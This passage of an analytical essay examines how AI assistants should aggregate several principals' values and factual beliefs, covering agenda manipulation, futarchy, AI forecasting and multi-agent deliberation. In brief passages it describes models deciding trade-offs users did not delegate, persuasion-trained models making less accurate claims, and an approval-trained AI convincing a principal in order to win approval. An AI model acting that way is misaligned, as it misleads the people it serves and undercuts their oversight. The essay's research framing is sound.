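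The audit used 1,000 invented sets of ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. The two rules disagreed in 600 of each. When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases. When the user told them not to decide the trade-off, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user let them decide, they always made a recommendation.

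This table shows how often a model's recommendation was the option with the highest total.

| | Invented ratings, nobody named to decide | Invented ratings, model told to decide | Film ratings, nobody named to decide | Film ratings, model told to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

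The models applied both rules correctly in all 1,500 trials where Du told them which one to use. But when Du didn't specify a rule, they didn't apply one consistently. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. Describing the options as restaurants instead of abstract choices raised the figure to 15% for GPT and 18% for Qwen, but made no real difference for Claude.

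Du studied only pairs of users with explicit ratings, and the prompt that let the model decide also asked for a short explanation, which may have affected the choice. Still, when two people share an assistant and don't mention voting rules, it will usually apply one anyway, and it may apply a different one next time. A single instruction makes the models leave the choice to the users. Even with that instruction, when both users had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases.

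### What the defences miss

The obvious defence is to let anyone submit questions. On the central bank's board, a member could put "prices will rise" back on the agenda. The board would then see that its three majority judgments contradict each other, but it would still have to decide which one to give up. Open submission also produces far more questions than people can answer, so somebody has to select and merge them. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) treats this as a separate aggregation problem. Members consider different issues relevant, and the outcome of a deliberation depends on how the group combines their agendas into a common one.

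Developers can also test several framings. If the answer stays the same, they can be more confident in it. If it changes, as with Bonn and Berlin, they learn that the result depends on the framing, but not which framing to use. They also can't test every framing. There are only three equivalent ways to ask two independent yes/no questions, counting the original and ignoring order and negation, but there are 840 ways to ask three and about 54 billion ways to ask four. Most of these would be absurd to ask, and somebody still has to choose the sensible ones.

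Publishing the agenda helps outsiders catch a manipulative chair. But the bank's two questions look innocent unless the reader knows that the chair dropped a third. Developers should therefore also publish the questions and candidate responses they rejected, with their reasons. This would make manipulation riskier, though it wouldn't prevent it.

Rules that resist duplicates make it harder to win by adding many paraphrases of the same response, but they don't help a response that nobody included.

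Committing to an agenda before anyone knows how people will vote would also help. The bank's chair had to know the members' opinions to pick the right questions. This defence is weaker when a language model can predict people's opinions, and it doesn't stop a developer from picking a bad agenda by accident.

### Is it a factual question?

To separate beliefs from values, somebody has to decide which questions are factual, and that decision is also an agenda choice. Suppose a company lets pharmacologists settle factual questions about drugs and lets all its principals vote on values. It must then classify the question of whether the advice about stopping the drug is safe. If the company calls the question factual, the pharmacologists will also decide how much risk is acceptable. If the company calls it a value question, everybody's guesses about the risk will affect the vote.

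The company can split the question in two, asking the pharmacologists how likely harm is and the principals how much risk they would accept. This is clearly better, but the company must still define harm. The chance of a hospital admission might be 1%, while the chance of any withdrawal symptom might be 40%. Both figures could be accurate, and principals who see only the second are more likely to vote for a refusal. The pharmacologists can't say which figure is relevant, because that depends on what the principals care about. The principals should therefore help choose the factual questions before the experts answer them.

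Asking for the facts before voting on the decision is a choice of order. List's work suggests a reason for this order that doesn't depend on who benefits: letting earlier decisions bind later ones makes most sense when the earlier questions are logically prior. People need to know how likely harm is before they can decide whether to accept the risk, but they don't need to make that decision to judge how likely harm is.

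## Whose factual beliefs should the AI act on?

Once the principals agree to ask how likely the drug advice is to cause harm, somebody still has to estimate that probability. If the benefit of answering is 1 and the probability of harm is 5%, Ana and Ben favour answering and Cal favours refusing. At 20%, all three favour refusing. Whoever supplies the estimate can therefore turn a majority for answering into a unanimous refusal without changing anybody's values.

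The number could come from the principals' pooled beliefs, from experts, from a prediction market or from the AI itself.

### The group or its experts

If the principals pool their own beliefs, no outsider imposes an opinion on them. But three people who know little about a drug will produce a poor estimate, and the outcome may depend on the pooling rule. The plain average of their probabilities is 10%, which leaves Ana and Ben indifferent. The geometric pool is about 8%, so a majority favors answering.

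A pharmacologist probably knows more than all three of them, but the group has to agree on who the experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the concerned experts and the sceptical forecasters disagreed so much that a group choosing which of them to trust would in effect have been choosing its answer.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson worries that experts in power might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most. He thinks giving them an official advisory role causes similar problems.

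### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's alternative is a form of government he calls futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly imply that it would raise welfare. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the part that handles information.

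The organisers run two markets on each proposed policy. In one, people bet on future welfare if the government adopts the policy, and in the other, on future welfare if it doesn't. After the decision, the organisers cancel all bets in the market whose condition didn't come true and return the money. Each market's price should therefore reflect the welfare traders expect under its condition.

Suppose the principals vote to give the assistant one point for each user it answers and subtract ten, their median weight, for each user the advice harms. Refusing scores zero. If traders expect harm in 5% of cases, bets on the average score after answering will trade at 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the assistant answers. If they expect harm in 20%, the price is −1 and it refuses. Cal has lost the vote on the weight. Ben's estimate of 20% affects the price only if he bets on it, but if he is right, he can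 profit from those who bet on 5%.

Hanson's main argument for markets is that anyone who spots a mistaken price can make money by correcting it, while people who overrate their own knowledge lose money and eventually stop trading. He notes that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. A market on one piece of drug advice might attract few informed traders, so it's unclear how far these results would apply to it.

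The separation of values from beliefs can also be incomplete. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may determine the exact form of a futarchy decision and the values embedded in it, even when a wider group approves it by vote. For example, whoever decides that only hospital admissions count as harm has a large influence on what the traders will find.

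### Do the prices show what a decision would cause?

The best-known objection to futarchy is that its market prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines Tesla's board using prediction markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders may expect a low share price if he is fired, but only because a falling share price would lead the board to fire him. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised a similar objection in 2015.

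Suppose traders think the chance of harm from the drug advice is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The company plans to run a trial and let the assistant answer only if the trial shows 5%. Bets on what happens after answering will be cancelled unless the trial shows 5%, so traders will price them as though the chance were 5%. If the company sees this price and skips the trial, it accepts a risk that traders put at 12.5%, which is too high for anyone with a weight of 10 or more.

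Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In one example, the organisers toss whichever of two coins has the more expensive contracts, and each contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect somebody to find out which kind it is before the market closes. If B turns out to be the tails kind, its price will collapse, and traders will get their money back because the coin won't be tossed.

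Dynomight also proves that no payout rule fixes this if the organisers cancel bets whenever the price is too low. Traders neither gain nor lose from their beliefs about the cancelled cases, so their bids can't reveal those beliefs.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that the distortion arises only if new information appears after traders set the price and before somebody decides. Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market and revealed the type of coin B 24 hours before the close. Before that, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the coins' actual chances.

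In Dynomight's next, harder version, the market is as likely each day to close without warning as traders are to learn the truth about coin B. Bets on B then stand 79.5% of the time and pay out 59% of the time overall, so a contract is worth about 74 cents (0.59 / 0.795), compared with 60 cents for A, and B can win because of this inflated price. Hanson accepts that such prices are misleading. He would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

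In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests letting people with inside knowledge trade, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise approve. The random rejections improve only the estimates of what happens without a policy. Randomly approving some proposals that the market would reject as well would be expensive for a government but easy for an assistant that faces the same question thousands of times. However, the assistant's developer would then be experimenting on patients in a randomised trial, and could count the injuries directly without needing traders to predict them.

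Hanson's reply works for a group that commits to acting on the price at a fixed moment and knows nothing the traders don't. An AI assistant rarely meets these conditions, because it keeps learning and often has private information about the user.

### Futarchy in use

A well-documented test comes from Optimism, a blockchain network whose members decide together how to spend its funds. In 2025, 430 forecasters trading with play money chose five of 22 projects for grants, while Optimism's usual grants council chose five from the same list. Both groups tried to pick the projects that would attract the most deposits to Optimism's family of blockchains.

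According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council chose two of the same projects, and deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The market also picked the project that performed worst among all those chosen.

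The traders' numerical forecasts were much less accurate than their ranking. They predicted that the five winners would gain about $239 million between them, which was roughly $200 million too high. Optimism suggests that traders had nothing to lose by exaggerating because they were using play money, and that some may have inflated forecasts to win grants for particular projects. A rough ranking may be enough to choose between grant applications, but the drug assistant needs a forecast accurate enough to show whether the chance of harm is above or below 10%.

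The traders had forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cutoff. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. The market may just have picked projects that would have grown without the grants.

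Decision markets have since spread, though on a small scale. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026) reports that they govern $50.5 million across 22 online organisations. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how people who propose a policy can raise its price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are still needed.

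Traders may also tamper with the outcome that settles a bet. SMU's *Stanford study pins Polymarket Bitcoin settlement manipulation contract design* describes bursts of bitcoin trading in the last seconds before bets on bitcoin's price settled. The researchers estimate that these bursts moved about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones. A drug company that had bet on its own product could similarly discourage injured users from reporting harm.

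### How good are the AI's own estimates?

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human teams on tournament questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20.03 points. Which systems a developer consults still matters, because a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the professionals beat every individual AI system.

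In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point about market prices deserves attention.

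Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for many of the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were the superforecasters and an AI system from the company Cassi. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

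This is good evidence for consulting a market where one exists. It also means the sources aren't independent. If an AI has read the market price, its agreement with the market adds little evidence. The same is true when principals agree with an AI they consulted before stating their beliefs.

Tournament questions are also easier than the question about the drug because the latter is causal. The assistant needs to know how much harm its answer would cause compared with a refusal, after which some users will stop the drug abruptly on their own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?", the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts think the systems have improved but still trail superforecasters.

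Nobody has yet measured how well AI systems forecast cause and effect. The institute plans to measure this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Alexander adds that human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress, citing among other examples a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

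For most requests, the AI's estimate is the only one available in time. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds. A developer could still use slower sources for dangerous questions that come up often, such as how often stopping a particular drug causes harm, and have the AI adjust that rate for the user's age and medical history.

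### Should several models talk it over?

A developer might get a better estimate by having several models discuss the question. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from different companies in a simulated chat room and asked them to agree on an answer. The models estimated how many discs were in a jar, judged research papers, looked for sabotage by another AI, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

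In all four tasks, the answers that groups agreed on were more accurate than the average of independent ones. For the jars, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.195 when the researchers averaged each group's first estimates and 0.164 when the group agreed on a number. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion helped less. The researchers also tested groups of copies of one model in two of the tasks, and discussion did not make those groups more accurate.

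Discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the facts about moral dilemmas and news stories among AI agents, assigned them opposing positions and let them talk for three rounds. They checked which facts still appeared in anything the agents wrote. With GPT-4.1, up to 72% of the facts critical to the issue had disappeared. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost less, between about 22% and 38%. The agents' positions also grew more alike. A single malicious agent could insert false information into the discussion.

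These percentages may overstate the damage, because the agents may have considered a fact even if none of them repeated it in the last round. The main experiments also used copies of the same model, an arrangement that produced no gain in the other study. But Wan and colleagues found that the loss also harmed the agents' moral judgments.

The two studies involved different tasks. A group that has to agree on one number can reach a good one without repeating all its evidence. But a group advising on the drug has to report that a history of seizures changes the risk, because the assistant will need that fact when a user with such a history asks. A developer could list the critical facts beforehand, include models from several companies in the discussion, and check the conclusion against the list.

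### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

If the assistant has a better estimate than Ben, it could act on the preference Ben would have if he accepted that estimate. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, thought the sum should include only preferences of this kind. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he distinguished people's manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

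Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's idealized wishes converge.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, this person wants box B. A helper could advise them to ask for B, open the boxes and let them look, or just hand over B.

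If the true chance of harm is 5%, Ben's request won't get him what he wants. Harsanyi's approach counts him in favour of answering, so the assistant answers if it follows the majority. Under Yudkowsky's approach, Ben's and Ana's wishes still conflict with Cal's unless further reflection leads them to agree. Leaving such a conflict alone isn't neutral, because an assistant that does nothing has refused to answer, which is what Cal wanted.

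The two proposals also differ in how well anyone can test them. A developer can test a prediction about Ben's informed preference by showing him the evidence and asking again. The prediction may be wrong, since correcting people's factual beliefs often doesn't change their policy views. Nobody can run a similar test of what Cal would want after growing up further with the rest of humanity. That process might also change how much weight he gives to harm, so the further an AI extrapolates, the less it separates beliefs from values.

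Neither proposal settles whose factual beliefs to use. If the evidence is limited, two fully informed people with different priors might still disagree, and the AI would have to choose a prior for each of them.

### Paternalism and consent

The usual objection to acting on informed preferences is that it's paternalistic. That objection is weaker than it seems in Ben's case, because he is deciding on behalf of the users, who bear the harm. Overruling his mistake about the risk doesn't interfere with how he runs his own life.

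It has more force when the user is the one overruled. Suppose a user believes the chance of harm is 1% and would accept anything up to 8%. If the assistant's estimate is 5%, it can say so and answer, since both figures are within the user's limit. If its estimate is 20%, a refusal matches the user's informed preference but takes the choice away from them. If the assistant tells them the figure first, like opening the boxes, they can still choose and can point out something it has missed.

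If the assistant answers and someone gets hurt, Ben can still truthfully complain that he never consented to its answering. Predicting that he would have consented if he were better informed doesn't amount to having his permission.

A group can avoid part of this problem by choosing its source of facts before anyone sees the estimates. Ben might agree to be bound by a panel of pharmacologists, even if he ends up disliking its estimate. He would have less reason to agree if he could already guess that the panel leans towards 5%. The group should also decide in advance what happens when the source changes. If Ben agreed to rely on a model that put the chance at 20%, and an update lowers it to 5%, his consent probably doesn't cover the new figure.

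### When everybody relies on the same model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 5% chance of misjudging a drug. If they judge it independently, about 50 will get it wrong, and those 50 can notice that the other 950 disagree. If they all rely on one model with the same 5% error rate, there is a 95% chance that none of them is wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. The expected number of mistakes is 50 in both cases, but if the shared model is wrong, all 1,000 hospitals make the same mistake and none disagrees in a way that would reveal it.

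Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Li and Hai's correlations show, so using several models helps less than one might hope. Some human experts or a market may catch the errors that models share, which is a reason to keep them in the process even after the AI becomes more accurate than either.

### An AI that changes the beliefs it serves

An assistant can also affect what its principals believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory each person had described, and belief in it fell by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated one misleading and the rest true.

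The same ability can mislead people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The models persuaded mostly by including many factual claims in their messages, and the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The study measured political attitudes, not factual beliefs, but it suggests that a developer who rewards a model for persuading people may also lead it to make more false claims.

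If an AI trained on approval convinces Ben that the chance of harm is 5%, he will approve of its answering whether or not the figure is right, and the reward model will treat his approval like any other preference. An AI that acts on informed preferences can likewise make its predictions about Ben come true by persuading him. Developers could limit the damage by asking principals for their probabilities before showing them the AI's, and by never counting a principal's later agreement as evidence for the AI's estimate.

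### Letting people contest the facts

People can challenge an estimate only if they can see it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a possible template. It publishes forecasts by experts, an online community and AI systems side by side, along with the reasons given by systems from three AI forecasting companies. European data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but someone who objects to a refusal still needs to know the estimate it was based on, such as 20%.

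The assistant should also state the probability at which its decision would change. In the drug case, a majority favours answering if the chance is below 10% and refusing if it is above. A critic who thinks the chance is 7% rather than 5% can then see that the assistant would still answer, while one with evidence for 12% has a reason to object.

The model that made the estimate is a poor choice to judge objections to it, because it will probably repeat any mistake it made. An independent panel could judge them for important questions. To limit how many objections the panel has to review, a developer could filter them as Community Notes does. That system, on the social network X, attaches a correction to a post only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. However, the filter may exclude a lone critic who has good evidence but can't persuade both sides.

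The assistant also needs a rule for what to do until the panel decides. Refusing to answer would let anyone block an answer by objecting, while carrying on could hurt people if the critic is right. The principals could agree on a rule in advance, perhaps that the assistant pauses only when the possible harm is irreversible and the critic offers new evidence.

Finally, the developer can follow up with users and publish how accurate the estimates were. People whose objections prove correct could get more influence over the next estimate. Unlike the winners of Critch and Russell's bets, they should get no extra say over how heavily to weigh harm.
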